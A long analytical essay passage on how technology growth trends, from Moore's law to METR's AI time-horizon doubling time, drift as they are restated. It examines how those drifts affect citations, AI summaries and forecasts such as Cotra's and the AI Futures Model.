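The two articles also disagree about the new open-ended tasks. Faisal writes that no model "cleared the bar" on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. It adds that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests cover a different kind of work from the tasks used to measure the doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

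### What people take the graph to mean

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing screenshots of the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart alone can't support that claim. METR addresses several common misreadings in its running record, and one of the researchers behind the 2025 paper described more of the chart's limits in a separate note for METR nine months after publication.

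| Common reading | METR's correction |
|---|---|
| The AI can work alone for that many hours | The hours are human hours and measure difficulty. AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete |
| The AI can reliably finish anything shorter | The headline figure is for 50% success, and some work needs 98% or more to be worth automating |
| The AI can do any kind of intellectual work of that length | The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter |
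| An eight-hour horizon means the AI can do a full-time job | The human times are closer to those of a new hire, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score |
| Doubling the horizon doubles automation | The remaining failures may be more complex and take more human work to fix |

The 50% in the headline figure is an average across tasks, so a model does not have an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which third a task belongs to can therefore get a much higher success rate than the average suggests by choosing which tasks to give the model.

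A long 50% horizon also doesn't imply a long horizon at high reliability. For the 12-hour model described earlier, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds. That number depends too much on the shape of the curve to trust, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The researcher's note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's entire suite contains.

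News reports can also replace the metric with something that has no unit. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) first describes the chart correctly, as an assessment of software development, then reports that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's doubling rate is for the time horizon, not for how good AI is. The article also explains an exponential trend as "a doubling in growth", which would mean that the growth rate doubles. In METR's trend, the horizon doubles while the growth rate stays the same.

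METR has not kept its own explanations entirely up to date either. Its GPT-5 example gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the first version of the test. METR raised the estimate to 214 minutes, about three and a half hours, in January. The old value was still in the explanation after the May 2026 update, although the public log listed the methods, corrections and new models.

### Equal multiples and unequal steps

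A doubling time is most meaningful if each doubling is a step of similar size. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

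In METR's January estimates, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 60 minutes. Frontier models thus crossed nearly all of the flat region within the window that starts in 2023, so some of the fast growth measured in that window may reflect how easy the region was to cross. The flat region can't explain all of the growth, because Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is a doubling every 3.7 months entirely above the region. Fithian's result casts more doubt on the comparison between early and late growth than on the claim that growth has been fast.

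The shape of the trend is also in dispute. METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data can't settle which growth curve is right. It also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own alternative fits raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Since the two analyses disagree even about the direction of the error, the 80% figures deserve less trust than the 50% ones.

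### How errors in human times affect the rate

METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take humans, which METR knows only roughly. By its own analysis, about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates used in place of missing times fall within a factor of four. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the task times by about 25%.

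Such errors do less harm to the trend than to any one horizon. If every task really takes c times as long as METR thinks, every horizon becomes c·h, and

ln(c·h) = ln c + ln h

If all the human times are off by the same factor c, the trend line for the log of the horizon moves up or down by ln c and its slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's data by treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the normal spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

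The reassurance fails if the error grows with the length of the task. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two but timed the short ones correctly, one of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 never happened, and the doubling time rises from 4.3 months to 5.1. Such an error is plausible because METR has measured times for few of its long tasks. In a note, a METR researcher reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR also gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data.

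### The gap between METR's tasks and company work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) questions whether the trend applies outside the test suite. It compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for matched models. For the frontier on 1 September, the METR-style horizon was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

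These ratios overstate how directly METR's measurements conflict with the companies' data. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's summary of many benchmarks, into time horizons, and is not a METR measurement. Naam's comparison therefore changes both the metric and the selection rule, and it uses the 80% horizon, on which METR and its critics already disagree. A large gap would also be unsurprising, because METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

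Naam's finding about growth matters more, because a constant gap would not change the doubling time. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-style extrapolations. But the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold down the internal horizon even as the models got better. Critics have objected that some of the tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Longer records of the same kinds of work, with human times for a fixed set of tasks, would help separate slower improvement from a change in what people ask AI to do.

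## What the cases have in common and where they differ

METR's trend is the youngest of the six, and restatements have already changed it in much the same way as the older ones.

| Trend | Original metric | Measurement window | Selection rule | Popular version | Parts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1959–1965 | Five devices from one company | Computing power doubles every 18 months | Metric, doubling time, selection rule |
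| Computing power per dollar | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Most of the 20th century | Best machines of their day | The same trend continues on AI chips | Metric (number format), selection rule |
| Kryder's law | Bits per square inch of disk | 1956–2005 | Disk drives, plus one laboratory result | Disk storage doubles every 13 months | Doubling time, metric |
| AI training compute | Operations in one training run | 2012–2017 | 15 well-known models that used a lot of compute for their time | AI compute doubles every 3.4 months | Selection rule, window, often the metric |
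| Scaling laws | Error in predicting the next token | None, because the formula has no dates | Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters | AI gets smarter as long as spending grows | Metric, fitted range |
| Time horizon | Human time for tasks that AI completes half the time | 2019–2025 | Frontier models on 170 mostly software tasks | AI gets twice as good every seven months | Metric, sometimes the doubling time |

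The metric changed in every restatement, usually to something broader. Component counts became computing power, disk density became capacity, training compute became AI performance, and the length of tasks AI can complete became how good AI is. The broader quantities matter more to most readers, but they are harder to check, and several have no agreed unit.

The errors also spread from one trend to another. *Scientific American*'s 2005 article on disks, OpenAI's first 2018 wording and Sam Altman's 2025 essay on the cost of AI all use the 18-month version of Moore's law as a baseline. Anyone who compares a new trend with Moore's law needs a rate for the law, and the popular one is easiest to find.

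### Who made the change

Later quoters caused most of the distortion of Moore's law by combining Dave House's 18-month doubling period with Moore's count of components. Readers can find the mistake by checking Moore's papers.

Kryder's law is harder to check because the magazine article that named it gave no doubling time for disks. In a similar case from medicine, people long credited William Stewart, a former US surgeon general, with the belief that medicine had conquered infectious disease. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* concludes that the legend grew out of second-hand accounts of remarks he had made more than two decades earlier, and that nobody had found a transcript of the speech. The quotation was believable because many doctors of the time did hold that view, just as the 13-month figure was believable because disk density had doubled every year around 2000.

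In the price trends, the people who updated the charts changed the metric themselves. They added newer chips and counted operations on lower-precision numbers, so a writer who copies the latest point exactly still repeats the change.

OpenAI edited its article without changing the date, so Synced's report of a 3.5-month doubling now looks like a misquotation, although it was OpenAI's figure when Synced copied it.

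METR handled its changes best, by announcing them and publishing the old and new estimates together. That helps people who go to METR's website, but two news articles still misreported the original doubling time.

The meaning of "scaling laws" drifted without anyone having to alter a number, because speakers applied the name of a fitted formula to claims about intelligence, spending and revenue. Mollick (2006) argues that something similar happened to Moore's law, which he describes as several different laws that replaced each other as the chip industry changed. Because they shared a name, they looked like one accurate prediction.

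Original authors can cause drift too, as Moore did when he changed the selection rule in 1975.

### Whether the errors always exaggerate

The table below compares some restated doubling times with measured ones for the same quantity and shows how far off a projection at the restated rate would be after five years.

| Restatement | Restated, months | Measured, months | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
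| Transistors per chip (Intel's 2002 web page) | 18 | 24 | 1.8 times too high |
| Disk density (*Network Computing*) | 13 | 18 | 2.4 times too high |
| Training compute (World Economic Forum) | 3.3 | 5.2 | About 100 times too high |
| METR's original trend (two news articles) | 4 | 7 | 86 times too high |
| AI chip speed (Christopher Mims's column, without its "more than") | 24 | 11.6 | 6 times too low |
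| Training compute (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) | 6 | 5.6 | 1.6 times too low |
| Training compute (the corrected online textbook) | 7 | 5.2 | 8 times too low |

These are examples and not a random sample, so the count of four to three means little. The same figure can be wrong in both directions. A doubling time of eighteen months is too short for transistor counts since 1975, but too long for the 1965 forecast that Intel's page claimed to describe.

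Whether a restated law overstates or understates the current pace often depends on whether the trend slowed or sped up after the original measurement. Growth in disk density and in training compute slowed, so the old rates are now too high. Progress on METR's tasks has probably sped up, so a writer who still quotes a doubling time of seven months understates the recent pace. Rounding can cause errors in either direction.

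Changes of metric are more one-sided, because the new metric is nearly always more impressive than the original. For example, replacing "operations in the largest training runs" with "AI capabilities" turns a measurement of inputs into a claim about results.

### Why wrong versions survive

One reason restated laws drift is that people copy references without opening them. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often this happens by studying misprints in citations. Of about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper, 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of these were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two authors who independently mistype a digit of a four-digit page number have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the same error, so repeated misprints almost certainly come from copying.

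If everyone who introduced a new misprint had read the paper and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers R would be the number of distinct misprints D divided by the total T:

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

But someone can also make a fresh mistake while copying. Allowing for this, and writing N for the number of citations, they obtained

R = (D/T)·(N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22

A further correction for the paper's finite number of citations gave 0.17, and they settled on about 20%. Their definition of a reader was generous, including anyone who had taken the reference from the paper itself or from a reliable database.

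The argument is weakest where it infers from a copied reference that the paper went unread, since some people read a paper and still copy the reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought this was rare but had no direct evidence. Estimates of how many citations are copied also vary widely. *Theory of citing* (2011), a later paper by the same pair, discusses one study in which six of seven citations were copies and another that put the share at 23%. They suspect that the lower figure missed citations copied from a third source.

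A wrong doubling time can reveal copying in the same way. For example, Futclick's figure of 13 months for Kryder's law cannot have come from the article Futclick cites for it.

Copying explains how an error spreads, but readers also have to believe it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how one medical claim gained authority. The claim was that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them. Ten of the papers had relevant data, and these ten received 214 citations. The four that supported the claim received 94% of those citations, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%.

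Much of the claim's authority came from papers with no data of their own. Greenberg found that 95% of the citation chains between papers passed through four review articles by a single research group. Three papers said that an earlier study had confirmed the claim, although that study had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients. Another turned "may represent early changes" into a statement of fact, which Greenberg calls citation transmutation.

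The claim that AI compute doubles every 100 days gained authority in much the same way, after a company website presented an unsourced remark in a survey as the finding of a new study.

Corrections don't always help, and some are wrong themselves. Many scientists repeat that spinach got its reputation for iron from a misplaced decimal point, which made its iron content look ten times too high. Rekdal, in *Shades of grey in academic citation practice*, traced the story back through its references. A 1995 article cited a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal*, which named no study, scientist or date for the error. Newer journal articles and books that appeared to confirm the story all relied on the same sentence from 1981. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), describing Rekdal's original 2014 paper, calls the decimal-point story an academic urban legend that had passed for the debunking of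 one. In a smaller example, Alfred Brenner's letter to *Physics Today* corrected one 18-month claim and added another.

Writers may cite even a sound correction in support of the error it corrects. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 opposed it. The US government page on Moore's law similarly recommended Moore's 2003 paper alongside the 18-month figure.

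The closest parallel to a trend law is a pair of irrigation figures. Thousands of documents state that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced the two figures through 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024. Only about 1.5% of the documents that others cited as support contained any data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains ended in a document that gave no evidence for the number or did not contain it.

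The metric had also drifted. Some writers turned 40% of calories into 40% of food, and others confused water withdrawn with water consumed, although much of the water withdrawn returns to rivers and aquifers. Puy and colleagues recalculated the figures from the available data and got 18–50% for wheat and maize and 45–90% for water.

The results also support the view that drift does not always exaggerate a claim. Hedged claims became firm in 9% of the citation chains, and firm claims became hedged in about 8%.

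### Error rates in medicine and how far they carry over

These studies follow individual claims, which researchers usually choose because they already suspect them, so the studies can't show how common misquotation is overall. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that checked 7,321 references against their sources. They estimated that 25.4% contained an error and that 11.9% contained a major one, meaning the source did not support the claim at all.

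Ten years later Baethge and Jergas updated the review with 46 studies and put the rates at 16.9% and 8.0%. The rates were lower because they divided errors by the number of quotations rather than the number of references, and authors cite the same reference about 1.56 times on average. Where a study had counted only references, they estimated the number of quotations. The same method gave 17.0% for the original 28 studies, and they found no improvement since the 1980s.

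Baethge and Jergas explained the change, so it is a revision. Anyone who puts 25.4% beside 16.9% without the explanation will suggest a trend that doesn't exist. According to Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, some earlier reviews had multiplied the ratio of errors to references by 100 and called the result a percentage, without noticing the mistake. Mogull's own estimate, calculated per quotation, was 14.5%.

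Citation error rates in other sciences are probably roughly similar to those in medicine. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all, close to the 8.0% rate of major errors in medicine.

The findings of the medical studies carry over less well to technology trends, because almost all the evidence comes from journal articles with references. People usually repeat trend laws in news reports, speeches, company web pages and blog posts, often with no source. None of the medical studies counted claims that needed a reference but had none.

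A trend law is also a single, widely repeated claim, so an average over thousands of different references may not describe it. Jergas and Baethge list three studies that each checked citations to one paper. In one, 53 of 150 references to an article on hand surgery were seriously wrong. In another, only 14 of 121 references to a primary care paper had any error. Jergas and Baethge left these studies out of their average because researchers may choose such papers for being often misquoted. The same caution applies to famous trend laws.

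The medical distinction between major and minor errors also fits doubling times badly. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which changes little in a paper on abscesses. An equally small error in a doubling time makes a projection less accurate with every year it covers.

### Summaries written by language models

People increasingly read research through AI summaries, which add another restatement between the data and the reader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten language models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. The study counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category instead of a specified group, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended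 an action.

Two of these changes each remove part of a trend statement. Leaving out which group the researchers studied removes the selection rule, and changing "doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2017" to "doubles every 3.4 months" removes the measurement window.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Asking the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them generalise more often, and DeepSeek's count rose to 87. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Medical experts' summaries of full articles also did not differ significantly from the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

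Peters and Chin-Yee overstate some of these results themselves. They describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The count rose from 20 to 89, or about 4.5 times. In their paper's summary, they also restate the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely".

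Most of the changes broadened the claims, but Claude 2 narrowed 13 of 200 conclusions and broadened 10. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not test doubling times, so the results show which details summaries tend to lose but are weak evidence of how often today's models lose them.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that one AI model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The experiment covered only that model and a few journals from one publisher. If the pattern is general, summaries of trend laws are vulnerable to it, because details such as OpenAI's reason for leaving out small models seldom fit into an abstract.

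*Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of biomedical papers and found that language models copied more of the source's wording than human authors did. Copying might preserve a qualification that a person would paraphrase away. But the study covered only small open models, and a summary that copies the source's words can still omit the date range.

Errors can also accumulate when models rework each other's text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Accuracy fell slowly when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai. One news item began with a lorry driver whose load of slabs had wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.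 The number survived but was attached to something else, like the seven months in the online textbook. A hundred rounds of translation is far from normal use, and the researchers found that stricter prompts and less random output reduced the loss of accuracy.

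## How a changed growth rate enters a forecast

Most forecasters take a growth rate from a paper, a chart or a news report rather than measuring it themselves. They put that rate into a formula, so any change introduced when the rate was restated carries into the forecast.

The rate often ends up as a constant in a program. Fogelson and colleagues, who compared AI developers on fixed and growing budgets, printed the code behind one of their charts. One line sets METR's doubling time to 7.0 months, and every later point on the curve depends on it, though most readers will see only the chart.

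A growth rate tends to lose its uncertainty interval when it enters a forecast as a single constant. METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023 was a doubling every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, but a program with one constant for the rate uses only the 131.

Forecasters can also multiply trends that overlap. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, partly because companies spend more and partly because each dollar buys more computing power. Multiplying this by the growth in chips' price-performance, which Fogelson and colleagues put at 1.36× a year, gives 5.6× and counts the improvement in chips twice. After five years, the projection is 4.7 times too high. Fogelson and colleagues instead divided 4.1 by 1.36, which leaves growth in spending of 3.0× a year.

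Finally, a forecaster can carry an old rate past its measurement window. How much harm this does depends on whether the forecast is of a level or a date. If the forecaster uses a doubling time T₁ when the right one is T₂, the projected level after t months is wrong by a factor of

2^(t/T₁ − t/T₂)

which grows exponentially with t. Reaching a target n doublings away takes nT months, so the error in a date is only proportional. Using 7 months instead of 4.3 makes the wait 63% too long, however distant the target.

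### Projecting a time horizon to the end of 2026

One example is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 13.2 months before the end of 2026, and METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Doubling time | Origin of the rate | Doublings | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
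|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original headline, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | METR's January 2026 estimate, models since 2023 | 3.1 | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | News reports of METR's November 2026 update | 3.7 | 61 hours |
| 2.9 months | METR's January 2026 estimate, models since 2024 | 4.5 | 110 hours |

All four rates come from the same organisation's work on the same kind of trend, but the projections differ by a factor of six after little more than a year.

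Restoring the intervals widens the range further. If the doubling time is between 107 and 161 days, the 40 hours in the second row becomes 27 to 65. The starting value is even less certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, that becomes 15 to 171 hours by the end of 2026. In a note for METR, one of the researchers behind the original paper said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. That narrower range still gives 29 to 55 hours.

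### Cotra's forecast and the later measurements

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, but probably around 40 hours. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5, horizons of 15, 24 and 40 hours imply doubling times of 8.0, 5.7 and 4.3 months. Two weeks later METR published 4.3 months as its central estimate for models since 2023, so its best estimate of the recent growth rate was near the upper end of what Cotra had thought likely.

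In March Cotra explained how she had reached 24 hours. The original METR paper gave a doubling time of 212 days. At that rate, a five-hour horizon at the start of January would reach 16.4 hours by the end of the year. She rounded the rate in her head to two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and then added a little in case growth had sped up. She also counted growth from January instead of from Opus 4.5's release date, which left out more than a month.

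Cotra had faster rates available to her. The same paper reported a doubling every 118 days since 2024, which would have given a forecast of 43 hours. The 2025 data alone suggested a doubling about every 3.5 months, which would have given 54 hours. The previous August, ryan_greenblatt had estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025. Cotra wrote that the 2025 rate had not been salient to her compared with the "two doublings a year" she had absorbed. She knew the measurement window and misquoted nobody, but the short version of the trend still shaped her forecast.

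Cotra concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide to the next one than the previous seven years. She was right in this case, but relying on the latest year is risky as a general rule because growth rates measured over short periods are imprecise. One participant in the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a post that put growth at tenfold a year, said a friend suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest estimates. If growth had gone back to doubling every seven months, Cotra's first forecast would have been too high.

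By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Getting from Opus 4.5's time horizon to 100 hours by then would require a doubling every three months.

The next test came on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update. By Faisal's account, the best models had reached tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon had doubled at least every 3.9 months since Opus 4.5. That would make Cotra's original median too low by a factor of 1.7 with six weeks of the year left. For her revised guess to be right, the horizon would have to more than double again in that time.

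This comparison is rough, because the 40 hours is a rounded figure from a news report and METR had changed its tasks in between. A rate calculated from two models also depends heavily on which two they are. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February instead of Opus 4.5 in November, and keeping the same 40 hours as the endpoint, gives a doubling time of up to five and a half months.

### "Internet traffic doubles every 100 days"

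In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry applied a much faster growth rate beyond the period in which it had been measured. UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones, became part of the telephone company WorldCom at the end of 1996. Its executives said publicly that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in its April 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*.

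Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, tested the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). They found that traffic had roughly doubled each year through most of the 1990s. In 1995 and 1996, however, it grew about tenfold a year, which means it doubled about every 110 days. The claimed rate was therefore nearly right for those two years, but it was out of date by the time the Commerce Department printed it.

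Few outsiders could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. NSFNET, the US government's research backbone, had published its traffic figures, but it closed in 1995, and the commercial networks that replaced it mostly kept theirs private. Between the end of 1996 and the end of 2000, doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by about 25,000, while the actual yearly doubling multiplied it by 16.

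Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Many of them failed after 2000, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. The economist J. Gregory Sidak argued in *The Failure of Good Intentions* (2003) that WorldCom's false traffic reports had encouraged other companies to overinvest. That is plausible, since a company that believed those reports would have expected to fill almost any network within a few years.

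It is much harder to say how much of the overinvestment the claim caused. Capital was cheap, a 1996 law had opened telephone markets to new competitors, and new equipment was multiplying the data each fibre could carry, so even an accurate traffic forecast would have left some cables empty. The amount of unused fibre also exaggerates the waste, because extra strands cost little once a company has dug a trench. The claim probably made investors more willing to pay for networks they might have financed anyway.

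### Seven months carried forward to 2040

The chart by Fogelson and colleagues extends much further than Cotra's forecast. It starts with GPT-4's release in March 2023, sets the horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and continues to 2040 with a doubling every seven months. The 25 doublings after Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a horizon of about 46 million hours, or 23,000 years of full-time work. With a doubling every 4.3 months, the 2040 horizon would be 65,000 times larger.

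The curve was already too low when the paper appeared in July 2026. It put the time horizon of the best models at about five hours, although METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in the spring. The seven-month doubling time also didn't match the chart's starting date, since METR had by then published the 4.3-month estimate for models since 2023.

The changed growth rate has little effect on the paper's argument, which concerns the shape of the curves. Suppose one developer increases its spending every year while another spends a fixed amount and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on a measure with a maximum, such as the chance of completing a four-hour task, because both approach 100%. It keeps growing on a measure with no maximum, such as the time horizon. Both results hold whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every four.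 Fogelson and colleagues call the curves stylised estimates, not forecasts, and anyone who quotes a horizon for 2040 from the chart leaves out that warning.

The doubling time matters more in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They ask what happens to time horizons if companies can't keep increasing their compute at the old pace. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies spend compute on experiments. When both kinds of compute grow steadily, algorithmic efficiency does too, and the horizon's growth rate becomes proportional to that of compute:

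future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, models reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% success seven years later than under the simple trend, because the 80% horizon is shorter and so has further to grow after the slowdown starts.

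The formula depends on how fast horizons grew in the past. Whitfill and colleagues estimated those growth rates from OpenAI data alone, from 2018 to 2025, so the result would change if horizons are now growing faster. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 5.1 doublings from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours. Those doublings would take 36 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months and 22 months at the January 2026 doubling time of 4.3 months. At the faster rate, models would reach month-long tasks in the autumn of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so most of the four-year delay would disappear.

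The faster rate is also hard to reconcile with the theory, which assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If horizon growth sped up while compute growth did not, something other than compute contributed. Whitfill and colleagues tested their assumption on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ mainly in size. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the models were trained. They don't consider this decisive, partly because gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

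### One parameter and a range of 22 years

Changing a constant doubling time shifts a forecast date only in proportion to the change, but assumptions about whether the doubling time itself will change can shift the date by decades. The best-known example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

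The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much progress this milestone required. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. A METR researcher calculated in the note on time horizons that changing this factor alone could move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the first doubling after Opus 4.5 takes 4.3 months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

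4.3 × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months

or 4.3n months if d is exactly 1. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of ten working years, which is twelve doublings away.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter (d = 0.9) | 31 | June 2028 |
| The same (d = 1) | 52 | March 2030 |
| 10% longer (d = 1.1) | 92 | July 2033 |

All three cases start from the same model at the same speed. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months. The AI Futures Model applies its factor to computing power adjusted for better algorithms, rather than directly to calendar time, so its dates differ from these.

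Existing data can barely distinguish these cases. The METR researcher thought there was a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but little evidence about how much faster. Fithian's finding that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were unusually easy makes the cases harder to distinguish, because part of the recent speed-up may come from the test's scale. If so, a forecaster who treats all of it as a lasting acceleration will choose too low a value of d.

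Dissatisfaction with this parameter led the same researcher to write METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which replaces the 33 parameters with eight and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and that algorithms were becoming 5× more efficient each year in January 2026. The median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. (The note gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.)

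The simpler model is still sensitive to its inputs, mainly to how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much progress it takes to automate more of the work. For the second input, the model assumes that moving from 50% to 73% automation could take anywhere from a 4.5-fold to a 67-fold gain in efficiency. The researcher also doubted that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because AI did little of this work before 2025.

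### The AI Futures Project's newer versions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasting model several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted METR's revised tests, added three new AI models and shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for one forecaster and 4.5 for another. These announced revisions to the inputs moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, although the shorter doubling time was only one of the causes.

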